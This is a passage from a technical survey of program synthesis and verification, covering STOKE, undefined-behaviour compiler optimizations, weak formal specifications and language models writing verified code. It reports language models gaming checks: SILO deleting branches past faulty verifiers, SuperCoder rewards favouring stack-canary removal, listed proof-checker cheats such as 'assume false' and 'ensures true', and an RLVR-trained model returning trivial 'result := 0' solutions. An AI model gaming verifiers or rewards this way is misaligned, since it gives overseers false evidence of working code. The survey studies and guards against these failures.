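2. It makes a random change. It may alter an instruction's operation or one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace or delete a whole instruction.
3. It accepts the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by d, it accepts with probability exp(−βd), where β is 0.1. A change that adds 10 to the cost therefore has a 37% chance, which helps the search escape from dead ends.
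4. When a candidate passes every test, STOKE calls an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The formula describes a starting state from which the two programs give different results. If no such state exists, the programs are equivalent. If one does, the solver returns it as a counterexample, and STOKE adds it to the tests.

STOKE found an 11-instruction program for the cryptographic routine, a multiplication from the OpenSSL library. The program ran 1.6 times as fast as code compiled by gcc at its highest optimization setting, and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand.

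### Low-cost programs that are wrong

The count of wrong bits can mislead the search even before a candidate passes any test. In one benchmark, the program must round a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. The usual method first fills the number with 1s, which makes many more bits wrong, so a search that has reached the always-zero program can't reach the right program through gradual improvements. STOKE failed to build a program from scratch for this benchmark and two others in a set of 25. Schkufza and colleagues say all three have "deceptively attractive" wrong alternatives.

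The cost function also sums terms for correctness and speed, so a fast wrong program can score better than a slow correct one. The documentation for the released software, StanfordPL's *STOKE*, shows a search for code that counts the 1s in a 64-bit number. At one point the lowest-cost program is a single instruction and a return, which is wrong but has a cost of 9, while the best program that passes the tests has a cost of 15. STOKE keeps separate records of the two for this reason.

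A candidate can also pass every test and still be wrong. The processor has one instruction that counts the 1s in all 64 bits of a register and another that counts only those in the lower 32. If no test uses a number longer than 32 bits, both pass, and STOKE sometimes returns the wrong one. The documentation describes STOKE's output as "optimal code that works on the testcases".

The final proof catches all these mistakes when the code has no loops. Such code executes a limited number of instructions, so one formula can describe what it does on every input, and the solver can search all inputs for a difference. A misleading score can then only waste time or make the search miss a good program. The proof still depends on the validator's assumptions, such as that the code accesses its stack memory only at fixed offsets from the stack pointer.

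Loops are harder to check because the number of steps may depend on the input. STOKE's bounded validator follows a loop only up to a set number of iterations. In the bit-counting example, a bound of 8 covers roughly the inputs of up to 8 bits. A bound of 64 covers all inputs, but the validator's running time grows exponentially with the bound.

Superoptimizers still normally prove the final candidate correct. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes superoptimizers in general as using a solver to prove each candidate correct. *EPSO* (2025), a superoptimizer for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, also checks candidates with a solver and collects counterexamples. It adds a separate safety check because the kernel can refuse to load a program even if its results match the original's.

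### What happens without the proof

The equivalence proof is optional in the released version of STOKE. The tutorial configuration guides the search with 8 tests and then checks the result on 1,016 others. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology show what can go wrong when tests are used instead of a proof.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, Schaap (2022) gave STOKE a sign function for floating-point numbers, the format that computers use for fractions. STOKE optimized it five times, and every rewrite mishandled zero, with one returning −1 and the others +1. The rewrites were not measurably faster than the original. Schaap notes that STOKE relies on randomised tests by default. Only two of the 2⁶⁴ bit patterns in this format represent zero, so uniformly random inputs would practically never include it, whereas Massalin's second test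 input for the same function was zero.

Another of Schaap's programs added up a list of evenly spaced numbers. STOKE's one successful rewrite was a line shorter, but in the printed code it runs forever whenever the list has two or more numbers. Schaap suspects the test generator is at fault, since it probably treats any program that loops for too long as stuck. Random 32-bit list lengths are mostly either enormous or negative, in which case the loop never starts, so tests of short lists would have been rare.

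Kowalewski (2022), in *Evaluating STOKE*, reports a rewrite that passed all the generated tests but crashed when the full program called it. The thesis presents a second faulty rewrite as a success. The original function takes a number x and three values a, b and c. It turns a into b, b into c, and c into a, and happens to return c for any other x. STOKE's version cut the running time by 51%, but as printed it returns c whatever x is.

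Random tests would almost never expose this. For random 32-bit numbers, x matches a or c about once in two billion tries, and in nearly every other case c is the right answer. Schkufza and colleagues' published rewrite of the same function has five instructions and does compare x with a and c. A proof over all inputs would have rejected the faulty rewrite and sign functions. These are only a handful of cases from student projects, so we can't estimate an error rate from them.

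### Rewrites that need not match exactly

For floating-point code, users can deliberately relax the specification by setting an allowed error, measured in steps between neighbouring floating-point numbers. If the allowance is five, the result may be up to five steps from the original. With this option, STOKE produced less precise versions of functions in an Intel numerical library, some of them up to six times as fast. Most of these rewrites could not be formally verified, so its developers searched for the inputs that caused the largest errors. Such a search can find a violation of the allowance but cannot prove that none exists.

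*Conditionally correct superoptimization* (Sharma, 2015) instead restricts the inputs for which a rewrite must be correct. A superoptimizer often has no information about which inputs a piece of code will receive in practice, and the fastest version may be correct only for those inputs. For example, a loop that copies one array to another can move several elements at a time if the arrays never overlap. Sharma's method infers such a precondition and proves that the rewrite matches the original whenever the precondition holds, even for code with loops. The rewrites often ran several times as fast as code from ordinary compilers.

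The proof does not cover callers that break the precondition. A program that passes overlapping arrays would have worked with the original code but may fail with the new version, so someone has to check that callers comply. Compilers create a similar risk when they assume that a program never triggers undefined behaviour, an operation for which the language standard sets no result.

### Language models that rewrite assembly code

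Neural networks can propose rewrites of much longer programs than STOKE's random edits can reach, but these rewrites are hard for solvers to check. In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a network called SILO on assembly functions from open-source software. When SILO produced a version that passed the checks and had a lower estimated running time than the compiler's, they added it to the training examples. The checks were a set of tests and two solver-based verifiers, one from STOKE and one from a follow-up project, which followed loops for up to four iterations.

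For 8.3% of the held-out functions, SILO produced a version that beat the compiler's and passed every automatic check. Manual review lowered the figure to 5.9%, so about 29% of the accepted rewrites were wrong. For the network before this stage of training, manual review lowered the figure only from 1.2% to 1.0%.

The most common trick was to delete a branch of the program. One function tested whether a line of email began with a full stop followed by a line break. SILO's version removed the second half of the test and always returned false, yet both verifiers accepted it as equivalent. Both detected the difference after Shypula and colleagues removed a jump instruction that no longer had any effect, so the fault lay in how the verifiers handled jumps. Incorrect rewrites that passed the checks during training could become examples for the network to imitate, and SILO learned to apply the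 trick to new functions.

*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) checks equivalence only with tests, without a proof. Its 8,072 programs average 130 lines and include loops that existing equivalence checkers cannot handle. A language model receives a C program and gcc's best assembly code for it, and writes a faster version. In training, the reward is zero if the new version fails any test and otherwise equals the speedup, so a version that runs twice as fast gets a reward of 2.

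Training raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46. Wei and colleagues call this pass rate "correctness", but they do not report how many of the passing programs are wrong on other inputs. The model never saw the tests, so it could not have copied their answers. The tests ran 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches in the evaluation programs, so a rewrite could break an untested branch without losing any reward.

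Some changes would pass the tests no matter how many ordinary inputs they covered. Wei and colleagues sorted the successful rewrites by Claude Opus 4, the strongest of the untrained models, into nine types, including "stack canary removal". A stack canary is a value the compiler places in memory so that the program can detect an attacker overrunning a buffer. Removing it saves a few instructions and leaves normal output unchanged. Because the tests compare only outputs, the model is rewarded for the saving and not penalized for removing the protection.

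Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026), in *sail-x86*, returned to proving equivalence, and restricted the code to blocks without branches to make this possible. They took 5,446 such blocks from the handwritten assembly of seven widely used programs and asked a language model for shorter versions. It proposed 789. A solver proved 714 of them equivalent to the originals and found counterexamples for 41. Another 29 remained undecided, and 5 were not valid assembly. Of the proposals the solver could settle, 5.4% were wrong. This rate measures the model's ordinary mistakes, since the procedure did not reward it for getting a wrong rewrite past the solver.

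These proofs depend on an accurate description of the processor, which SILO's verifiers lacked. Ueyama and Shinagawa's description covers 96% of the instructions in Intel's manual. They compared it with real processors one instruction at a time, then used it to run whole operating systems, including Linux and Windows 95, which exposed errors that the instruction tests had missed. The formal description does not cover floating-point arithmetic or programs that run on several processors at once.

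## Compilers that follow the language standard against the programmer's intent

An equivalence proof relies on a description of the programming language as well as the processor. C compiler developers take that description from an international standard, and they count an optimization as correct if it preserves what the standard requires. A compiler can meet this condition and still delete a security check that the programmer wrote on purpose. The standard sets no requirements for some operations, and it has no way to describe some properties, such as what a program leaves behind in memory.

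### An overflow check that a compiler may delete

In the C standard, undefined behaviour is what happens when a program does something on which the standard "imposes no requirements", such as dividing by zero or following a null pointer (a pointer to nothing). CMU SEI's *MSC15-C. Do not depend on undefined behavior* explains that anything the standard doesn't define is undefined too.

Some of these gaps exist because processors handle the same operation differently. *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on ARM and 1 on Intel's x86. If C required either answer, compilers for the other processor would have to add instructions.

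Integer overflow is a similar case. It happens when a result is too large for the space that holds it. On most processors the number then wraps round, like an odometer rolling over, but C guarantees this only for unsigned integers, which cannot be negative. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, a program can do anything if a signed integer overflows, and can misbehave even before the overflow.

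Wang and colleagues found checks like the one below in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter. A program is about to write `len` bytes into a buffer, a block of memory that starts at address `buf` and ends at `buf_end`. Suppose addresses have 32 bits, the buffer runs from 1,000 to 1,100, and an attacker supplies a length of 4,294,967,000. The sum of `buf` and `len` is too large for 32 bits, so the processor's result wraps round to 704.

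| Line | Purpose | In the attacker's run |
|---|---|---|
| `if (buf + len >= buf_end) return;` | Reject a length that runs past the end of the buffer | 704 is below 1,100, so the program continues |
| `if (buf + len < buf) return;` | Reject a length that makes the sum wrap round | 704 is below 1,000, so the program stops here |
| Write `len` bytes, starting at `buf` | Do the work | Happens only if the second check is missing |

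Overflowing a pointer is undefined behaviour, which means the standard sets no requirements for a run in which it happens. This allows gcc, the GNU compiler, to delete the second line. In every other run that the standard covers, `buf + len` is the true sum, which is never less than `buf` because `len` is unsigned. The second condition is therefore always false in those runs, and deleting the line doesn't change them. In the attacker's run the original program overflows the pointer, so any behaviour conforms to the standard, including writing four billion bytes over whatever lies beyond the buffer.

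For an original program P and an optimized program Q, the rule is:

∀x. D(P, x) → Q(x) = P(x)

Here D(P, x) means that P runs on input x without undefined behaviour. The guarantee applies only when D(P, x) holds, and an attacker who can choose x can make D(P, x) false.

Compilers have also deleted code other than overflow checks. In a Linux network driver, a programmer followed a pointer before checking whether it was null. Following a null pointer is undefined, so gcc removed the check, which turned a mild defect into a way for an attacker to gain higher privileges. In a FreeBSD library function, a programmer mixed an uninitialized variable into the seed for random numbers, hoping to add randomness. Reading such a variable is also undefined, so clang discarded the whole calculation, and the seed no longer depended on the time of day or the process ID.

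### How STACK finds code that a compiler may discard

Wang and colleagues built a tool called STACK to find such code, which they call unstable, before a compiler removes it. They reasoned that programmers sometimes write plainly useless code, such as `if (0)`, but seldom write code that is useless for a subtle reason. If a check is redundant only because of a rule about overflow, the programmer probably misunderstood the rule.

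STACK looks for removable code in each function twice. The first pass uses a more forgiving dialect of C, in which arithmetic wraps round and a null pointer is an ordinary address. The second pass uses real C, by adding the assumption that the program never triggers undefined behaviour:

Δ(x) = for every piece of code e, Rₑ(x) → ¬Uₑ(x)

A compiler may assume that a program never does anything the language standard leaves undefined. It may therefore delete code that no input can reach without triggering undefined behavior somewhere in the program. The checker STACK looks for such code in two passes, the first without this assumption and the second with it, and reports code that becomes removable only in the second.

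In the Linux driver, the program reaches the error exit only if the pointer is null. But by then it has already dereferenced the pointer, so Δ requires the pointer not to be null. A solver finds no value that meets both conditions, so STACK flags the exit.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, Wang and colleagues ran STACK on operating systems, databases, security libraries and other software, and developers confirmed and fixed 161 new bugs, several of which were security holes. The developers of Kerberos, a system for verifying users on a network, fixed all 11 bugs that STACK reported and judged one remotely exploitable. Both gcc and clang had rewritten checks in the multimedia software FFmpeg in a way that let a malicious file cause reads outside a buffer.

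In the database Postgres, anyone who could submit a query could crash the server by dividing the most negative 64-bit integer by −1. The programmers had written a check for this case but placed it after the division, and on some processors the division stops the program before the check runs. Their replacement check relied on another undefined overflow, and STACK flagged that too.

The Postgres crash did not depend on optimization, so the total of 161 is not a count of checks that compilers had deleted. Of all 68 Postgres reports, nine led to prompt fixes after Wang and colleagues showed how to crash the server. Another 29 concerned checks that at least one of two commercial compilers already discarded. Twenty-six were "time bombs", checks that none of the 12 compilers in the study yet removed, and four were false alarms.

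STACK also gave at least one warning for 3,471 of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in a release of Debian Linux. Wang and colleagues measured the rate of false alarms only on Kerberos and Postgres, where it was low, so the Debian figure counts packages that may contain unstable code. Lowering the optimization level is not a reliable defence, because some compilers removed unstable checks even at their lowest level.

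### Souper's systematic search

An ordinary compiler has a fixed set of handwritten optimizations, which use only part of the freedom the standard allows. Souper, a superoptimizer for the compiler framework LLVM, searches for new ones. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how Souper takes a fragment of LLVM's internal code and looks for a more efficient replacement. It first tries a constant or an existing value, then one new instruction, then two. It uses counterexample-guided synthesis, and a solver must prove each replacement correct for all inputs, whereas STOKE's proof is optional.

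Souper has one addition instruction that wraps round and another, `addnsw`, that is undefined if a signed sum overflows. The choice of instruction determines whether the solver can prove that the constant "false" can replace the check `x + 100 < x` for a 32-bit signed integer. With wrapping addition, the solver can refute the replacement with x = 2,147,483,647, because the sum wraps to a negative number. With `addnsw`, the solver ignores inputs that overflow, so the proof succeeds. LLVM's C compiler, clang, normally translates signed addition into the kind that is undefined on overflow.

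When Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to build LLVM, Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting clang was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. Microsoft added 40 optimizations to its Visual C++ compiler based on Souper's suggestions.

Several programs in the SPEC benchmark suite misbehaved after Souper optimized them, unless the team turned off its use of undefined behaviour. Some SPEC programs were already known to contain undefined operations, which LLVM's usual optimizations can happen to leave harmless. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that one could view Souper as "a hostile re-implementation of STACK", one that breaks faulty programs where STACK would issue a warning. Even with Souper's use of undefined behaviour turned off, some of LLVM's own tests gave wrong answers, which the team attributes to undefined behaviour in LLVM's source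 code.

### Whether the programmer or the standard is at fault

The check `x + 100 < x` had already caused a dispute ten years earlier. felix-gcc (2007), in *[Bug c/30475] assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, complained to gcc's developers that the compiler had removed an assertion meant to prevent overflow. pinskia (2007), in *[Bug c/30475] assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, replied that the code was broken under the standard. pinskia argued that felix-gcc was writing in a language where signed integers wrap, while gcc compiles C.

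pinskia also argued that the code trusted its inputs when it should have checked them. For this example, a programmer can test whether x is greater than the largest integer minus 100, a comparison that never overflows. pinskia closed the report without a change to gcc.

Compiler developers cannot accommodate every programmer's own understanding of C, and the standard is the one text they share with programmers. The freedom it gives compilers also allows faster code. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) gives the example of a loop with a 32-bit counter on a processor with 64-bit addresses. If the compiler can assume the counter never overflows, it can store the counter in 64 bits and avoid a conversion on every pass. This makes the loop up to 40% faster on some processors.

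Critics reply that a standard few people can follow is a bad specification. Wang and colleagues quote Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who wrote that such optimizations "make no sense", and the Postgres developer Tom Lane, who called them a "creative reinterpretation of basic C semantics". Mistakes by experts support the critics. An early version of Unix contained an overflow check of this kind before C had a standard, and the Postgres team replaced one unstable check with another.

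Compilers could also treat the check differently without breaking the standard. In a shorter 2016 article with the same title, Wang and colleagues propose that a compiler use the overflow flag that many processors set after an addition, so that the check works as the programmer evidently intended. Compiler developers have already made some concessions, such as clang's default of not optimizing based on the rules about which values an enumerated type can hold, because too many working programs break those rules.

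pinskia was right that gcc conformed to the standard. Whether the standard is a good specification depends partly on how much speed programmers get in return. felix-gcc timed one small program and found no benefit: it took 69,859 cycles normally and 69,606 with an option that makes signed integers wrap.

### How much speed undefined behaviour buys

Lopes, who has long worked on LLVM, initially expected a larger benefit. In a 2023 mailing-list reply to Popescu, Lopes doubted that the gains were negligible and suggested measuring each kind of undefined behaviour separately. For their joint study, they modified LLVM so that they could switch off its use of 18 kinds of undefined behaviour, one at a time or all together. They then ran 129 speed tests on 24 programs, totalling 7.3 million lines of code, on Intel, AMD and ARM processors.

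Popescu and Lopes treated changes of up to 2% as noise and concluded that the overall gains from exploiting undefined behavior were "minimal". Switching off all 18 kinds of exploitation together caused more slowdowns than switching off any one. On the ARM machine, however, programs ran faster on average without the exploitation when the compiler used link-time optimization, which analyses a program's separate files together.

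They examined 12 of the larger changes in detail. The largest slowdown was 13%, in the data parser simdjson, and link-time optimization eliminated it. Standard compiler methods could fix all the slowdowns among the 12 except two, one of 4% in simdjson and one of 3% in the database SQLite. Another program, jpegxl, became 7% faster because some added code happened to move a frequently run loop to a better position in memory.

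None of the 12 cases came from making signed overflow wrap, the setting that would have preserved felix-gcc's assertion, though the group of arithmetic settings that includes this one slowed one video encoder on almost every configuration. These results are compatible with a 40% gain in one loop, since a single loop may account for little of a program's running time.

The study covers one compiler, and Popescu and Lopes say they probably missed some uses of undefined behaviour. They did not measure any gain in security. Still, their results weaken the argument that C compilers need to exploit undefined behaviour to produce fast code, at least for programs like those they tested.

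### A secret that stays in memory

Removing undefined behaviour from C would not protect every security measure. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) discusses a function that reads a secret key, uses it, and then sets the variable holding it to zero so that an attacker can't find the key later, for example in a copy of the computer's memory.

The program never reads the variable again, so the zero is a "dead store", an assignment that cannot affect the result. Compilers routinely delete dead stores, and researchers have formally proved this optimization correct. The compiled function returns the same answer as before but leaves the key in memory. Here the programmer has broken no rule of C, so pinskia's defence does not apply. The standard does not specify what remains in memory after a function returns.

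D'Silva and colleagues explain the gap by defining equivalence relative to an observer. Let obs(π) be what the observer can see of a run π. The source program P and the compiled program Q are equivalent if:

for every run π of Q there is a run τ of P with obs(π) = obs(τ), and the same holds with P and Q exchanged

Deleting the write of zero preserves equivalence if the observer sees only the returned value, but not if the observer also sees memory after the function returns, because P leaves a zero there and Q leaves the key. Correctness proofs usually don't state which observer they assume. They also use an idealized machine in which a function's local variables cease to exist when it returns, so there is nothing left to erase. A proof of this kind would have allowed the removal of stack canaries, just as SuperCoder's tests did.

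The idealized machine also leaves out timing. A programmer may give both branches of a secret-dependent choice the same number of multiplications and additions, so that an attacker cannot tell from the running time which one ran. If one branch repeats a calculation, the compiler may emit code that does it once and reuses the result. That branch then finishes sooner, and the difference can reveal information about the secret.

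Programmers can work around some of these problems. Microsoft supplies a memory-erasing function that its compiler will not remove, and C's `volatile` keyword marks accesses that the compiler must carry out. But D'Silva and colleagues report that programmers misuse `volatile` and that compilers sometimes mishandle it. Programmers can also turn off all optimization, but this can make programs five times slower. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues describe a familiar disagreement over such bugs, in which compiler developers expect users to understand every assumption, while users may wrongly believe their compiled code is secure.

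A stronger equivalence check would have to include the leak, which can be much harder to verify. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether removing dead stores preserves a program's results. Checking whether the removal introduces a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, which means no efficient general method is known. For programs in general it is undecidable, so no algorithm can always give the answer. Deng and Namjoshi therefore built an optimizer that runs in polynomial time and removes a dead store only when it can establish that the removal is safe, although this means keeping some that it could have removed.

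## Proved-correct programs whose specification was too weak

A compiler can delete the code that erases a secret because its formal model doesn't represent what stays in memory. A specification can also be too weak when the formal language could express the full requirement but the person who wrote the specification left part of it out. A program can then be proved to meet its specification on every input and still do the wrong thing on all of them.

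### Copying a linked list

A linked list is a chain of records in memory, each holding a value and the address of the next record. SuSLik, a synthesizer for programs that work on such structures, takes a precondition and a postcondition. Like Manna and Waldinger's method, it searches for a proof and gets the program from the proof. Costea, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Read-Only Specifications for Better Synthesis of Programs with Pointers*, give it this specification for copying a list:

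{r ↦ x ∗ ls(x, S)} listcopy(r) {r ↦ y ∗ ls(x, S) ∗ ls(y, S)}

Here r ↦ x means that the memory cell r holds the address x. ls(x, S) means that a list starts at x and S is the set of its values. ∗ means that the parts it joins occupy separate memory. Before the program runs, r points to the original list. Afterwards, a list still starts at x, r points to a second list, and both have the same set of values.

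A set does not record order or repetition. For the list [5, 3, 5], S is {3, 5}, so the specification accepts [3, 5] or [5, 3, 3] as a copy. It also lets the program rearrange the original. Costea and colleagues call the specification incomplete for this reason and write that "one hopes that such a program is unlikely to be synthesised".

SuSLik's program copied every value in the right order, but at each step it attached the newly copied remainder to the original list and the old remainder to the copy. Both lists ended up with the right contents, so the program met its specification. The swapping was pointless, though, and it could break a larger program in which another thread relied on the original list staying unchanged.

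Costea and colleagues fixed this by adding permissions to the description of a list. The longer term ls(x, S, a, b, c) has one permission for freeing the records, one for changing the values and one for changing the links. In the new specification, the original list's permissions are variables that the caller fills in. The program must work whatever the caller chooses, including "read-only", so it cannot write to the original. The copy's permissions are all "mutable".

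During its search, SuSLik needs a writable record for the copy. Under the old specification it could use one from the original list, but the new specification makes those records read-only, so they cannot match the requirement for a mutable record and SuSLik has to allocate new memory. The resulting program is slightly shorter and leaves the original list unchanged.

The same annotations help with a function that should set every value in a list to zero. Costea and colleagues explain that, without them, a similar specification would also accept a program that changed the list's length arbitrarily or freed the whole list. Making the links and records read-only rules this out without a separate statement about length. The annotations gave stronger guarantees in 22 of the 28 benchmark tasks. In the other six, the program has to modify the entire structure, so no part of it could be made read-only.

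A stronger specification can also make the search easier. For one version of a task that copies a tree, SuSLik applied 2,673 proof rules without the annotations and 82 with them, because the annotations stopped it from exploring programs that wrote to the wrong places.

The specification for the copying task still constrains only the set of values in the new list, so it allows a copy that drops repeats or changes the order. It is reasonable to hope that SuSLik won't return a program that removes repeats, since that program would need extra code to find them. That hope is much less reasonable when the unwanted program is shorter than the intended one.

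### The vericoding benchmark and its audit

Language models can write a program and its proof together. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this vericoding and offer 12,504 formal specifications for testing it. The specifications are in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and Lean (a language for proofs that a computer checks). They come from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and language models translated many of them between languages.

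A model receives a specification with gaps where the code and proof belong, usually without a plain-language description. A script checks the model's text for known ways of cheating, inserts it into the gaps and runs the verifier. If something fails, the model gets the error messages and can try again, up to five attempts in total for most tasks. The table leaves out 4,006 Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues reported separately.

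| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

These rates are already out of date. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67% of the Dafny tasks taken from an older collection, DafnyBench. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.6% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 on the paper's own tasks from the same collection, although the model was allowed up to 20 turns with the verifier.

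Bursuc and colleagues looked for four ways in which a model might get past the proof checker without doing the task:

- The model can tell the checker to accept a claim without proof, by writing `assume(false)` in Dafny or Verus or `sorry` in Lean. Anything follows from a false assumption, so every requirement then goes through. The script rejects such text.
- It can replace the postcondition with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The remedy is to stop the model from editing the specification.
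- It can copy an implementation that the specification gives away. Dafny and Verus have "ghost" functions, which proofs can use but running code cannot, and these partly prevent it.
- It can open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, so that the checker ignores the specification in between. Bursuc and colleagues prepared for this trick, but no model tried it.

Ma and colleagues built similar protections into a training reward. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores lower than an unfinished proof that leaves the specification unchanged. These protections hold the model to the specification it was given, but they don't help if that specification is wrong. Ma and colleagues take the supplied specification as fixed, so their 97.6% is the share of programs that met it, whatever its quality.

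To check the quality of the specifications, Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and source, at most about 125 in total. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The models had given trivial solutions to some weak Dafny specifications, and Bursuc and colleagues counted this as correct behaviour. They say the faulty specifications are still valid tasks, though not the intended ones.

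One weak specification concerns convolution, an operation that slides one list of numbers along another and adds up the products. The Lean version requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length would pass. The Verus version was translated from the Lean one and has the same weakness.

The 9% is a rough figure because the sample is small and has the same number of outputs from each source, regardless of the source's size. The sample also includes only tasks that a model solved. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so weak ones are probably more common among the solved tasks than in the whole benchmark. The set of 4,006 Lean tasks fits this pattern. Bursuc and colleagues set these tasks apart because the specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions, and GPT-5 solved 38.0% of them, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks.

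Weak specifications also arise without machine translation. *DafnyCert* (2026), which presents a method for testing specifications, reports that an earlier tool found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug let an incorrect program pass the verifier.

Bursuc and colleagues also added natural-language descriptions to one group of tasks, and the success rate did not improve significantly. This experiment cannot show whether the descriptions led models to write better programs, because the score counts any program that verifies. A model that used the description to write the intended program would score the same as one that wrote a trivial program that passed.

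### The empty list that passes as sorted

Task LC0033, one of the Lean tasks, shows how a formula can look right and accept almost anything. The program should return a list's distinct values in increasing order, so that [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123] becomes [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. For an input list l, the specification is:

result is sorted, and ∀x. x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ count(x, result) = 1)

The count is the number of times x occurs in the result. A language model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof that this program satisfies the formula, even though the formula seems at a glance to require that the result contain exactly the values of l, once each.

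The proof is sound. If the result is empty, "x ∈ result" is false for every x. The count is always 0, so "count = 1" is false, and so is the whole right-hand side. An "if and only if" between two false statements is true. An empty list also counts as sorted.

The formula accepts partial answers for the same reason. Take any sorted list that contains some of the input's values, once each:

- If x is in this list, then x is in l and its count is 1, so both sides are true.
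- If x is not in this list, its count is 0, so both sides are false.

The formula does reject a list that repeats a value or contains a value not in the input, because the left side is then true and the right side false. It therefore accepts one output for each subset of the input's distinct values, so an input with k distinct values has 2ᵏ accepted outputs. The example above has six distinct values and 64 accepted outputs, only one of which is correct.

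The count on the right-hand side mistakenly depends on the result itself. If a program leaves x out of the result, the count of x falls to 0, and the formula no longer requires x.

Moving the closing bracket does not fix it. The formula would then be:

∀x. (x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧ count(x, result) = 1

This requires every integer to occur once in the result, including integers that are not in the input. No finite list can do that, so no program could satisfy the specification. A working repair requires a count of 1 only for values that are in the result:

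∀x. (x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧ (x ∈ result → count(x, result) = 1)

This, together with the requirement that the result be sorted, leaves one acceptable output for each input. The table compares the two specifications on the input [5, 3, 5].

| Output | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects: 3 and 5 are missing |
| [3] | Accepts | Rejects: 5 is missing |
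| [5] | Accepts | Rejects: 3 is missing |
| [3, 5] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [3, 5, 5] | Rejects: 5 occurs twice | Rejects: 5 occurs twice |
| [3, 4, 5] | Rejects: 4 is not in the input | Rejects: 4 is not in the input |

LC0033 already contains an "if and only if", the phrase that fixed Lahiri's specification for shared array elements, so looking for that phrase is not a reliable way to check a formula. A single ordinary test would have caught the error that a proof about every possible input missed, because the task file lists the nine-number example as a test and the empty list fails it.

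### Training a model against weak specifications

Training can make a model regularly produce trivial solutions that it used to produce only occasionally. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards, with rewards from the Dafny verifier. This method is known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The tasks were programming exercises from the vericoding benchmark, 618 for training and 265 for validation. Tan's prompts described each problem in ordinary language, which most of Bursuc and colleagues' prompts did not.

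The model wrote eight programs for each training prompt, and each program received a staged reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program compiles, verifies and passes the cheating check | 1.0 |
| The program compiles and passes the cheating check but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The cheating check compared the program's preconditions and postconditions with the original ones. It also rejected commands that switch off verification, such as `assume false`. Training then made the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above average for their prompt.

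The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. Part of this is credit for programs that only compiled, but simple arithmetic shows that the part is small. If v is the share of programs that verified and b is the share that only compiled, then:

v + 0.1b = 0.581, with v + b ≤ 1

It follows that v is between about 0.53 and 0.58. More than half of the programs met their specifications.

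Tan then examined how the model had earned this reward. The training software had saved the model's answers to five validation prompts at every checkpoint. During training, the answers became shorter and settled into repeated templates, and many of the programs that passed verification contained hardly any code.

One of the five prompts was an exercise about packing cowbells. Its postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model's solution was one line, `result := 0`. This satisfies the postcondition for every valid input but doesn't attempt the exercise. The solution passed the cheating check because the model hadn't changed the specification. The prompt described the exercise, but the score didn't depend on that description, as with Codex's C compiler.

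The task in another prompt was to compute the area of a farm that remains after some land is taken out. The specification included a helper function that computes the answer, a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's output. The model's program only called the helper.

Five of the 265 prompts are enough to show that these solutions occurred, but not how common they were. Tan presents the inspection as a diagnosis and concludes that the reward overstated the model's progress in writing real programs.

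Tan then removed poor specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the intended task, and on how much of the solution it gave away. Tan kept 1,149 tasks, allowing specifications that gave away a little of the solution. Tan kept the smallest share of the programming exercises, 196 of 677, compared with 294 of 443 tasks from DafnyBench. Some rejected tasks may have had good specifications but been too easy.

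A new training run on the filtered tasks earned much less.

| Average validation reward | Original tasks | Filtered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Best checkpoint | 0.581 | 0.247 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.539 | 0.097 |

The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how much of the reward came from gaming, because several things changed at once. The filtered tasks came from more sources, the filter had removed the easiest ones, and the model had to answer in a stricter format. The model did worse on these tasks even before training, when it had learned no tricks from the reward.

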